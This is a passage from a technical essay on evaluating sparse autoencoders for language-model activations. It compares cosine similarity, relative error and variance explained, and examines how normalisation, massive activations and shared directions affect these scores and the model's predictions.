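The two figures for the longest quarter are compatible with each other. If every reconstruction in that quarter is 9.5 times too long, the squared error is between 72 and 110 times the squared norm, depending on the reconstruction's direction. For a score of −183.5, the variation within the quarter would then have to be between 39% and 60% of its total squared norm, an unremarkable share.

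An autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues trained separately, with different code, partly replicates this result, scoring −136 on the longest quarter. It is therefore reasonable to believe that standard autoencoders for this layer make some reconstructions far too long.

The number of tokens affected is much less certain. The score for the longest quarter pools squared errors, so a few massive activations could by themselves produce the −183.5. If the 9.5 is the total length of the reconstructions divided by the total length of the activations, they could also produce most of that ratio. The fault might then affect only about 1% of tokens instead of 25%.

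The autoencoder may have overshot on these tokens because its training left them out, as the training of the public layer-7 autoencoder described in the first section did. Training on them would probably have corrected the fault, since squared error gives the longest activations the most weight, and returning the zero vector would have reduced the relative error from at least 8.5 to 1. This remains a guess, because Naihin and Stambler list no such filter among their training settings.

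The number of affected tokens also determines which measures would detect the fault.

| Measure over all tokens | 25% of tokens 9.5 times too long | 1% of tokens 9.5 times too long |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | no effect if the direction is right | no effect if the direction is right |
| Median relative error | small effect | almost no effect |
| Average relative error | rises by about 2 | rises by about 0.08 |
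| Variance explained | at most −17 | strongly negative if those tokens hold most of the variance |

If only massive activations are affected, the pooled score is the more sensitive measure, and the average relative error could easily be mistaken for that of a slightly less accurate autoencoder. Computing c, ρ and e separately for the 1% of tokens with the longest activation vectors would reveal the fault in either case. Naihin and Stambler have released their code and trained autoencoders, so others can compute the overall score and the scores for each quarter on the same set of tokens.

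## How a direction shared by all tokens inflates both measures

Cosine similarity and relative error both depend on where the activations lie relative to zero. If every activation contains the same large vector, an autoencoder can score well on both measures by returning only that vector. Weighting tokens equally does not help, because the shared vector improves every token's scores.

### A dictionary that ignores its input

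Suppose each activation is the sum of a vector of length 3 shared by all tokens and a token-specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. The token-specific parts point in different directions and average to zero. Each activation then has norm √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16.

If a dictionary's features never activate and its bias equals the common vector, it returns that vector for every token. The inner product x·x̂ is 9, so the cosine is 9/(3.16 × 3) = 0.949. The relative error is 1/3.16 = 0.316, and γ is exactly 1. The dictionary still explains none of the variance, because the common vector is also the mean activation.

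The next table adds dictionaries that recover part of what is specific to each token.

| Reconstruction | Variance explained | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vector only | 0 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| Common vector and half the token-specific part | 0.75 | 0.988 | 0.158 |
| Common vector and 90% of the token-specific part | 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.032 |

A useless reconstruction here has a cosine of 0.949 and a perfect one has 1, so a cosine of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant reconstruction would score on the same activations.

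Let m be the mean of the activations after each is scaled to norm 1. A constant reconstruction has the highest average cosine with the activations when it points in the direction of m, and that average is ‖m‖. The average cosine between the activations of two randomly chosen tokens is ‖m‖², so the baseline is the square root of this average. In the example, two random activations have an average cosine of 0.9, so the best constant reconstruction scores √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

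Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the average cosine between random tokens in four language models, using 500,000 pairs from Wikipedia text. They also split each cosine into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. The last column below is the square root of the average cosine.

| Model and layer | Average cosine between random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Best constant reconstruction |
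|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.94 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.86 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.99 |

These layers are among the most extreme, but a constant reconstruction would score at least 0.7 in all of them, far above the chance level of 0.036. A single coordinate accounts for most of each average. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

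The relative error has a similar correction. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, define R as the norm of the mean activation divided by the root-mean-square norm of the activations. The mean squared norm is the squared norm of the mean plus the variance, and so

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖² = (1 − R²) × fraction of variance unexplained

In the example R² is 0.9, so the relative squared error is ten times smaller when activations are measured from zero than when they are measured from the mean. Cao and colleagues found that R generally increased as a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model trained, most clearly in its early and middle layers. The same reconstruction quality would therefore give a lower relative error late in training than early in training.

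### Choosing an origin

The centred cosine and the centred relative error subtract a fixed vector o from both x and x̂:

c_o = (x − o)·(x̂ − o) / (‖x − o‖ ‖x̂ − o‖)

e_o = ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x − o‖

Subtracting o from both x and x̂ leaves the error vector x − x̂ unchanged. If o is the mean activation, the constant dictionary has a centred relative error of 1 and a centred cosine of 0/0, which most code would record as 0.

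Without centring, shrinkage towards a large bias can also look like an error of direction. After centring, the dictionary that recovers half of each token-specific part has a cosine of 1 and a γ of 0.5, so its error is entirely one of length. Measured from zero, γ is 0.97, and 97% of the squared error is angular.

One argument for keeping zero as the origin is that the normalisation before each block, in the form Sun and colleagues describe, divides an activation by its distance from zero. The uncentred cosine therefore compares the directions that the next block receives, with the common vector included.

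Variance explained uses the mean activation as its origin. Grandien and colleagues centred and normalised their foundation-model embeddings in advance, which may be why their cosines matched their unexplained variance so closely. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) subtracted each layer's mean before computing cosines between activations at adjacent layers. This removes the part that all tokens in a layer share. They did it to control for the growth of norms with depth, but cosines already ignore norms.

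The mean is a poor origin when a few activations are extremely long. In the earlier example of 99 tokens with norm 10 and one with norm 1,000, the long token moves the mean by 10. Subtracting the mean then adds the same vector of length 10 to every ordinary token, which creates the kind of shared direction that centring is supposed to remove. If the ordinary tokens average to zero and are at right angles to the long one, a dictionary that returned zero for all of them would have a centred cosine of 0.71 on those tokens. Computing the mean over only the ordinary tokens avoids this.

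A third possible origin is the autoencoder's decoder bias. Naihin and Stambler subtract this bias from each activation before comparing it with the encoder's directions. This is reasonable inside an encoder, but it would be a poor way to compare autoencoders, since each learns a different bias. A bias far from the data would also improve the score. If the bias were at a distance of 100 from every activation, an error of length 1 would count as only 1%.

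Measuring from any origin close to the data also brings back the problem of small denominators. An activation in the residual stream is almost never near zero, but it may be near the mean. Suppose a token in the example has a token-specific part of length 0.01, and its reconstruction misses by 0.5. Its relative error is 0.17 when measured from zero and 50 when measured from the mean. Medians and trimmed averages help, as they do for very short activations.

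The extreme case is the marker that many models place at the start of a text. In the models that Sun and colleagues study, a token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so a marker in the first position has the same activation in every text. If these markers were scored as a separate group, subtracting the group's mean would leave only zero vectors, and computing the score would require dividing by zero.

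### Which changes leave a score the same

The table shows whether each score stays the same after each of three changes to both the activations and their reconstructions. The centred measures use a mean recomputed after each change.

| Measure | Adding one vector to every token | One scale for the dataset | A separate scale for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | same | changes | changes |
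| Variance explained | same | same | changes |
| Average cosine | changes | same | same |
| Average relative error | changes | same | same |
| Average centred cosine, mean as origin | same | same | changes |
| Average centred relative error, mean as origin | same | same | changes |
| Normalised error of Gao and colleagues | changes | same | same |

No row has "same" in all three columns, and no useful measure could, because a measure unaffected by shifts and by separate scales for each token would give the same score even if every error were a hundred times smaller. Suppose we shift the origin to one token's activation, shrink that token's activation and reconstruction a hundredfold, and then shift the origin back. The activation is back where it started and no other token has moved, but this token's error is a hundred times smaller. Repeating this for every token shrinks all the errors by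 the same factor.

Anyone scoring a dictionary has to choose what the score should leave out. The uncentred measures are unaffected by the length of each token's activation vector, and variance explained is unaffected by the vector common to all tokens. The normalised error of Gao and colleagues gives long tokens no extra weight and prevents a constant reconstruction from scoring well. The rescaling has to come before the subtraction of the mean, because otherwise the long tokens would largely determine the mean.

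### Long tokens and large directions

A score can look good despite poor reconstructions if a few tokens have very long activation vectors, or if every token has a large component in the same direction. Weighting tokens equally fixes only the first problem. In Ohagwu's Pythia results, for instance, equal weighting revealed large errors that were not apparent from variance explained.

When one direction is large in every token, the remedy depends on whether the component along it varies between tokens. Suppose the component of length 3 in the example points one way for half the tokens and the opposite way for the other half. The mean is now zero, so centring changes nothing. A dictionary that reconstructs only this component still has a cosine of 0.949 and a relative error of 0.316, and it now also explains 90% of the variance. The scores would show that the rest is missing only after removing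 the direction from both x and x̂.

| What dominates | Equal weight per token | Subtracting the mean | Removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few very long tokens | works | can make it worse | works if they share a direction |
| The same vector in every token | fails | works | works |
| One direction, varying between tokens | fails | fails | works |

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates in their models also drove the differences in cosine between pairs of tokens. If these coordinates had been roughly constant, they would have raised every cosine, but other coordinates would still have determined which pairs were most similar. To test this, they removed the largest coordinate, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, and in BERT's layer 11 only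 4.6%. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed, but 23% after three.

Subtracting the mean brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary most. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked best of the corrections tested. For a reconstruction, this division would give much more weight to errors in coordinates that vary little, so the result would be a different measure and not just a corrected cosine.

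Cao and colleagues give evidence that nearly all tokens share a vector. In the inputs to the feed-forward part of their Qwen3 model's last layer, almost every token had a positive cosine with the mean, while cosines with another leading direction were mixed in sign. In deep layers late in training, the mean also accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical extreme coordinate value. Both results are for inputs to a block rather than the residual stream, where most autoencoders operate, so the shared vector could be larger or smaller there.

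### A third of the variation, hidden in 0.04%

Delisle and Tan studied a dominant direction in the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (the direction along which activations vary most around their mean) holds 99.89% of the variance. Their autoencoders for that layer explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

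Both figures are correct. If w is the first component's share of the variance, then

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

The autoencoders reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004. The table shows the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Share of first component | Unexplained, total | Unexplained elsewhere | Ratio |
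|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 26% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 21% | 4.5 |

The Qwen autoencoders rank best of the four by total variance explained but worst by variance explained outside the first component.

Delisle and Tan report cosines mostly between decoder directions from different training runs. They did not measure the cosine between activations and reconstructions, or the relative error of individual tokens. Whether these per-token measures would have revealed the missing third depends on why the first component is so large.

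### Which models have which problem

If the first component is large only because a few tokens have very long vectors, leaving those tokens out should shrink it. Leaving out the first position of each text shrank it in Llama but not in Qwen, as the previous section mentioned. The table includes two more models and a second test, in which Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the component with the average value at the same position and measured how much the model's loss increased.

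| Model | Share, all tokens | Share, without first position | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.86 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the first position accounts for nearly all of the dominance. The loss barely changes because a token's position is enough to predict its value. But the Llama result depends on the start marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without one, the share was still 91% after they excluded the first position. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding the first position lowered the share only from 77% to 67%, but excluding all special tokens lowered it to 15%.

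Long activations also occur beyond the start of a text, so the direction in Qwen may not be large in every token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) lists starting words, delimiters, and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", as places where they occur. The loss test fits the explanation that Qwen has long activations at such tokens, since the positions of these tokens vary from text to text.

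Delisle and Tan's other figures allow a rough check. In their Qwen sample, 1.88% of tokens had very large norms. Suppose these tokens share one large component along the dominant direction, and all other tokens have none. The component would have to be about 15,000 to produce the reported variance, and it would move the mean by 1.88% of that, or about 280. Their reconstruction errors imply that ordinary tokens lie about 290 from the mean along this direction, so the large-norm tokens can explain almost all of the dominance. There is similar evidence from a related model, Qwen3-8B, where dropping the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms cut the component's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.

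Equal weighting should therefore help in Qwen, but only if activations are measured from a suitable origin. Every ordinary activation has the same offset of about 290 from the mean of all tokens, and reproducing this offset improves the autoencoders' scores. On ordinary tokens alone, the autoencoders leave 1.4% of the squared distance from that mean unexplained, but 28% of the variation outside the dominant direction. If the relative error is similar across these tokens, 1.4% corresponds to a centred relative error of 0.12 and a centred cosine of about 0.99. These centred scores would obscure the poor reconstruction almost as much as variance explained does.

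A released Pythia-160M autoencoder shows how much a few tokens with long activation vectors can change a pooled score. Delisle and Tan tested it on contexts of different lengths. It left 2.4% of the variance unexplained with 128 tokens per context and 11.9% with 2,049. The error outside the first component hardly changed, going from 19% to 18%. The tokens with long vectors make up a smaller share of the sample in longer contexts, so they lower the unexplained share of the variance less.

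None of these tests can detect a vector that is identical in every token, because a principal component describes variation around the mean. For GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel report an average cosine of 0.623 between tokens after the first position in layers 2 to 11, so a constant reconstruction could score about 0.79 on those tokens. Yet without the first position, the largest component holds only 3.9% of the variance, which on its own would suggest that no direction dominates. Equal weighting handles GPT-2's few very long activations but not the vector its ordinary tokens share.

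## What errors of angle and length do to the model's predictions

A reconstruction affects a language model's predictions only through later layers. In most transformers, each of these layers first normalises its input, which removes the input's length. This is the main reason to judge a reconstruction by its direction. But length still has an indirect effect, and two errors of the same angle can affect predictions very differently.

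### What normalisation removes

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that Qwen, Llama and Gemma models use. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²) = √d · g ⊙ x/‖x‖

Here d is the number of coordinates, g is the vector of gains, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have root mean squares of 3.54 and 35.4, so with gains of 1 both become (0.85, 1.13).

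GPT-2 and Pythia use the older LayerNorm, from *Layer Normalization* (2016). It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and applies the gains and a learned shift. If every coordinate becomes ten times as large, so do the mean and standard deviation, and the output stays the same. The outputs of both RMSNorm and LayerNorm therefore don't depend on the length of each token's vector.

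In practice, code adds a tiny constant under the square root in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the output depends very slightly on length. With coordinates of typical size 1, a constant of 10⁻⁶ changes the output by less than one part in a million.

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models for *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024). They found that normalisation reduced the standard deviation of the vectors' norms by a factor of 10 to 100. Some variation remained because the gains and shifts change each vector's length slightly.

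A reconstruction that points in exactly the right direction therefore gives the next layer the right input, even at half the right length.

### How length comes back

Each layer adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream, so halving x leaves the addition unchanged but doubles its size relative to x.

If x has length 10 and the next layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the sum points 16.7° away from x. If a reconstruction has the right direction but only half the length, adding the same vector turns it by 31.0°.

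| Reconstruction's length | Turn after the addition | Error of angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half) | 31.0° | 14.3° |
| 9 | 18.4° | 1.7° |
| 10 (correct) | 16.7° | 0° |
| 20 (double) | 8.5° | 8.2° |
| 95 (9.5 times) | 1.8° | 14.9° |

The length error has become an angle error, which the next normalisation does not remove. The following layer then receives an input that points in a slightly wrong direction, so what it adds may also be wrong.

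If what later layers add doesn't change when x is doubled, the doubling has the same effect on the final direction as halving those additions. Errors of length should therefore matter less near the end of the network, where few additions remain. After the last layer, length has no effect on the predictions because the final normalisation removes it.

Small errors of length should also matter little. In the example, making the reconstruction 10% too short causes an angular error of only 1.7°, whereas an unbiased reconstruction with a norm ratio of 0.9 already has an angular error of 25.8°. But the reconstructions in Naihin and Stambler's longest quarter, at 9.5 times the right length, would leave later layers almost unable to change the token's direction.

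### Equal angles can have unequal effects

RMSNorm's gains make the model more sensitive to some directions than to others. RMSNorm first puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, then multiplies each coordinate by a different gain, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that LayerNorm's outputs also lie on an ellipsoid.

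For example, suppose an activation lies along a coordinate with a gain of 1. One reconstruction leans 10° towards a coordinate with a gain of 3, and another leans 10° towards a coordinate with a gain of 0.1. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the activation. The gains change these angles to 27.9° for the first and 1.0° for the second.

Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation rotated the vectors by a non-trivial angle at every layer, including in Llama-3, which uses RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides each vector by a positive number, which can't rotate it, so the rotation in Llama-3 must come from unequal gains on the vector's components.

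One possible correction is to multiply both x and x̂ by the gains before computing their cosine. Naihin and Stambler suggest a similar change for their cosine-scored encoder, which ignores the gains. But each later layer has its own gains, so no single correction works for every layer. The weights that follow the gains also scale some directions more than others.

LayerNorm also removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal, because it subtracts the mean. An error along that direction lowers the cosine but does not change what the next layer receives.

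### Where no normalisation follows

The argument for direction is weaker for autoencoders that reconstruct the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer. GPT-2 adds that output to the residual stream without normalising it first, so the output's length determines how far it turns the stream. If an attention output of length 3 turns a stream vector of length 10 by 16.7°, a reconstruction with the right direction but half the length turns it by only 8.5°.

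Gemma 2 is an exception. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its residual stream as

new stream = old stream + RMSNorm(O(attention output)) + feed-forward output

where O is a linear map. Doubling the attention output doubles the result of O, and RMSNorm then removes the change. For attention outputs in Gemma 2, length therefore has no effect, directly or indirectly, apart from the tiny constant. For feed-forward outputs, as this equation defines them, it does. Whether length matters depends on the exact point where the autoencoder is attached.

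### Swapping directions and norms in Qwen3-8B

Naihin and Stambler tested the importance of direction without using an autoencoder. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts, at layers 9, 18 and 27 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they swapped either the directions or the norms of the two activations and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

Swapping directions changed the predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping norms, and the ratio grew with depth. A second test replaced one token's direction with a random one, keeping the norm the same, and compared the effect with that of multiplying the norm by factors between 0.5 and 5.

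| Layer | Random direction compared with rescaling |
|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 times the KL divergence |
| 18 | 3.5 times |
| 27 | 11.6 times |

The two tests give such different results mainly because most ordinary tokens in a layer have fairly similar norms, so swapping norms changes little. Swapping the directions of two unrelated tokens replaces nearly everything the model has computed about each.

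The relative error e puts both changes on the same scale. If two tokens have norms of 100 and 110, swapping the norms gives an e of about 0.1. If their cosine is 0.5, swapping the directions gives an e of √(2(1 − 0.5)) = 1, about ten times as large.

KL divergence exaggerates this difference. It is zero when the predictions don't change and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the error. A tenfold difference in e would then produce a hundredfold difference in KL divergence, even if the model were equally sensitive to both kinds of error. The rule is inaccurate for an error as large as 1, but it illustrates why a ratio of 87 doesn't necessarily mean that direction matters 87 times as much.

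The second test is fairer because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the original, which gives a relative error e of about 1.41, while rescaling by 0.5 to 5 gives errors of up to 4. Direction still matters more than length at all three layers, but only by a factor of 2.2 at layer 9.

Both ratios grow with depth. Naihin and Stambler give two explanations. The first is that RMSNorm progressively erases magnitude, but a single normalisation already removes all of it. The second, which appears in a figure caption, is that fewer layers remain in which magnitude can influence direction. This second explanation follows from the residual-stream argument.

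The paper also reports that changing direction at layer 18 has about 10 times the effect of changing the norm. That matches neither 3.5 nor the 219 that the paper gives for swapping, apparently at the same layer. The ratio depends heavily on how the experimenter changes direction and norm. Typical autoencoder errors also change direction less than either test does, by perhaps 20° to 35° instead of 90°.

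### Relative or absolute error as a predictor

In another experiment, which bears more directly on relative error, Naihin and Stambler removed one feature's direction from each activation and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If f is a unit vector along the feature, this moves an activation x by |x·f|, which is the absolute error. Dividing by ‖x‖ gives the relative error, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between x and f.

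For each feature, they then checked whether the inner product x·f or the cosine correlated better with the change in predictions. Apart from the sign, this compares absolute error with relative error.

| Model | Normalisation | Features for which the cosine predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 44% at layer 9, 65% at layer 18, 78% at layer 27 |
| Mistral-7B | RMSNorm | 74–88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMSNorm | 52–90%, with about 53% at layer 20 |
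| Pythia-2.8B | LayerNorm | 100% at layer 8, 40% at layer 24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 83–90% in shallow layers, 50–70% in deep ones |
| Falcon-7B | LayerNorm | 90–100% in shallow layers, 40–47% in deep ones |

When tokens were split into quarters by norm, the share for Qwen was only 40% to 70% within each quarter. Naihin and Stambler treat this as a caveat, because part of the overall result comes from comparing long tokens with short ones. That is expected when choosing between relative and absolute error, though, because the two are proportional among tokens of equal norm and can disagree only when norms differ.

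The residual stream explains why absolute error might be the better measure in early layers. Suppose two activations, of lengths 10 and 20, each have an error of length 1, and later layers add a vector of length 100 at right angles to each. The relative errors start at 0.1 and 0.05. If the errors don't change what later layers add, both end near 0.01, because most of the final length comes from the added vector. The same absolute error can therefore do nearly the same final damage to activations of different lengths. In practice, the errors also change what later layers add, and that effect depends on the relative error. In Qwen, the cosine does better with depth, which fits this account.

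In the LayerNorm models the trend is reversed, and the cosine-scored encoder also loses its advantage in deep layers. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm, by subtracting the mean, preserves information about magnitude that RMSNorm erases. They call this an open question and have not tested it.

The explanation conflicts with LayerNorm's invariance to scale, which Zhang and Sennrich list as a property of both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors in all seven of their models, including Pythia-6.9B, have on average almost no component along the direction that LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes. On such vectors, LayerNorm and RMSNorm do nearly the same thing, apart from LayerNorm's learned shift.

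Information about a token's norm can still reach a layer if long activations tend to point in particular directions, as massive activations do, but RMSNorm would pass on that information too. The low figure for Gemma-2-2B at layer 20 is further evidence that the type of normalisation is not the whole explanation.

The comparison may simply be uneven. Naihin and Stambler trained their Pythia and Falcon autoencoders on 5 million tokens, but most of their Qwen autoencoders on at least 50 million. The models also differ in many ways besides their normalisation. A fair test would require training two models that differ only in the kind of normalisation they use.

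### Changing only the length of a reconstruction's error

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee ran early and influential experiments on how reconstruction errors affect a model's predictions, using Bloom's autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced the activations with several alternatives that each kept some property of the reconstruction, and measured the change in predictions over 2 million tokens.

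| Replacement for x | Error | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| x, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | length only | almost none |
| the reconstruction x̂ | angle and length | large |
| x̂, rescaled to the length of x | angle only | slightly larger |
| random vector at the same distance from x | mostly angle | 2.2 to 4.5 times smaller than for x̂ |
| random vector with the same cosine to x | mostly angle | similar to the row above |

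Bloom had trained with an L1 penalty, which shortens reconstructions. The first row shows that shortening the original activations by the same amount hardly changed the predictions, so the reconstructions' length was not the problem. This agrees with the 1.7° in the earlier example, but it may not hold for length errors as large as a ninefold overshoot.

Restoring the length of x̂ did not help either. It slightly increased the effect on the model's predictions, which Gurnee attributed to the larger squared error. When the direction of x̂ is imperfect, restoring its full length increases the squared error unless x̂ was far too short.

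At the same distance from x, the autoencoder's error surprisingly changed the predictions far more than a random error did, at every layer. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so the difference did not come from a few bad tokens. Loss also rose 2 to 4 times as much.

Two points at the same distance from x can lie at different angles to it. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to x, so adding it makes x longer as well as turning it. An unbiased reconstruction is shorter than x and lies at the largest angle possible at its distance from x. When e² is 0.19, the reconstruction is 25.8° from x, while x plus the random vector is 23.6° from x. When e is 0.8, the angles are 53° and 39°.

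The random vectors with the same cosine remove this difference. Gurnee scaled them to the length of either the activation or the reconstruction, and they had about the same effect as the vectors at equal distance. The excess harm therefore came from the particular directions of the autoencoder's errors, and it can't be detected from the angle or the distance.

Gurnee next considered whether errors add up across tokens, since an autoencoder may make similar mistakes on neighbouring tokens while random errors are independent. Replacing the activation of only the 32nd token in each text reduced all the effects. But the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random vector on the prediction at that token. The same was true at the next token for every layer except layer 11.

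The harm to the model's predictions varied a great deal between tokens. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random vector, while many others did much more. Tokens whose reconstructions did much more harm than the random vectors at one layer tended to show the same excess at other layers, but this excess was not correlated with how common the token was.

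The gap was smaller for attention outputs, where the reconstruction had 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of a random vector. The change in length accounted for more of the difference there, though this varied by layer. Length should matter more for attention outputs because GPT-2 adds them to the stream without normalising them first. Gurnee explained the smaller gap by noting that one layer's output is only a small part of the stream, and Lieberum and colleagues gave a similar explanation for theirs in *Gemma Scope*.

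A reader who matched cosines instead of distances found the opposite for attention outputs in GPT-2's first layer, where a random change produced a KL divergence of about 2.6 and the autoencoder's error produced 0.46. The reader suggested that autoencoder errors might affect predictions less than random errors at low cosines and more at high ones, but this layer was unusually sensitive to changes.

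### Is a random error the right comparison?

Gurnee's objection, the main one to these experiments, is that a random vector may be less harmful than a real autoencoder error. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. A random error spreads evenly over all 1,000, so half of its squared length has no effect. An autoencoder's error probably lies mostly in the 500 dimensions that activations occupy.

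If KL divergence grows with the squared error in the directions that affect the model's predictions, the autoencoder's error would then increase it twice as much as a random error of the same length. For this to explain the largest observed ratio, 4.5, the model would have to ignore about 78% of the dimensions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the objection by repeating Gurnee's experiment with more realistic errors. In one version they moved x along the difference between two other real activations. In the other they used the difference between two vectors drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Both kinds of error point mainly in directions along which activations vary.

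Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions harm the model's predictions much more than ordinary random vectors at the same distance. But the realistic errors generally did much closer to the same amount of harm as the reconstructions. At layer 6 the amounts were nearly equal, for autoencoders with various numbers of active features. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why.

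Most of Gurnee's gap therefore seems to come from the comparison with random vectors rather than from a fault specific to autoencoders, but the autoencoders' errors are just as harmful either way. The case for using angle to measure harm is also weaker, because an error along a typical difference between activations can do several times as much damage as a random error at the same angle.

The choice of realistic error also affects the results. An earlier method moved x directly towards another activation, which subtracts part of x. Lee and Heimersheim found that this changed the predictions more than moving x the same distance along a difference between two other activations, so they left x out of the directions in their new comparisons. The geometry above may explain part of this difference, since a step that shortens x while moving it sideways turns it further than a purely sideways step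 of the same length. But an unbiased reconstruction also subtracts part of x, because its error x̂ − x has a cosine of −e with x. Matching the angle as well as the distance would make the comparison fairer.

They also extended the errors of different autoencoders to the same lengths. Among ordinary autoencoders, those with fewer active features had more harmful errors, even at equal length. As the errors were extended, the harm stayed low over an initial plateau and then rose more quickly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) likewise found GPT-2 more sensitive to changes towards model-generated activations than to changes in random directions. Artificial activations built from autoencoder features lacked the plateau that surrounds real ones.

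Given a plateau, reconstructions with the same average c or e can harm the model's predictions by different amounts. Moderate errors on ten tokens may hardly affect the predictions, while an error beyond the plateau on just one token does.

### When larger errors do less harm

Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions generally reconstruct activations less accurately but have a low KL divergence, so reconstruction error and harm to the predictions can be only loosely related. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of such autoencoders, the effect on the predictions stayed small until the errors reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82.

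*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reports that training an ordinary autoencoder on both KL divergence and squared error for just its last 25 million tokens removes 20% to 50% of the extra loss. Several other corrections, including small linear adapters, give similar gains, and combining them adds little. This suggests that ordinary autoencoders share a type of error that training on squared error alone does not remove but that is easy to correct.

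*ScopeSAE* provides another example, with 64 active features per token.

| Autoencoder | Normalised squared error | KL divergence as reported |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

RouteSAE has a larger error than TopK but changes the model's predictions less. ScopeSAE changes the predictions more than either, yet the model's loss falls below its normal level, so the actual next tokens become more likely. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to prediction, which sharpens the predictions.

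Removing an irrelevant part of the activation would raise the reconstruction error but leave the KL divergence unchanged, so the higher KL divergence must come from parts that affect the predictions. Whether ScopeSAE harms the model also depends on the measure, because it improves next-token loss but reproduces the model's own behaviour less faithfully than TopK.

In some settings, the size of an error is still a useful guide to how much it harms the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues split the errors of autoencoders for layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a remainder. They added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance it recovered. Averaged over many tokens, each part recovered performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the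 linear part. The same may not hold for a single token, or for autoencoders trained in different ways.

### Why angle and length cannot rank harm

The gradient of the loss explains these exceptions. It is a vector, here written G, that gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate of x changes. For a small error, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gives the approximation

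change in loss ≈ G · (x̂ − x)

If φ is the angle between the gradient and the error, this becomes

change in loss ≈ ‖G‖ ‖x‖ e cos φ

When x reaches the rest of the computation only through a normalisation, making x ten times as long makes the gradient G a tenth as large. The product ‖G‖‖x‖ in the formula therefore stays the same, so the relative error e limits how much the loss can change, whatever the activation's length.

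A small rescaling of x changes the loss in proportion to G·x. After the last layer, G·x is zero, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the normalisation, because the normalisation cancels the rescaling. In earlier layers it need not be zero, because later layers add their outputs to x and the length of x affects the direction of the sum.

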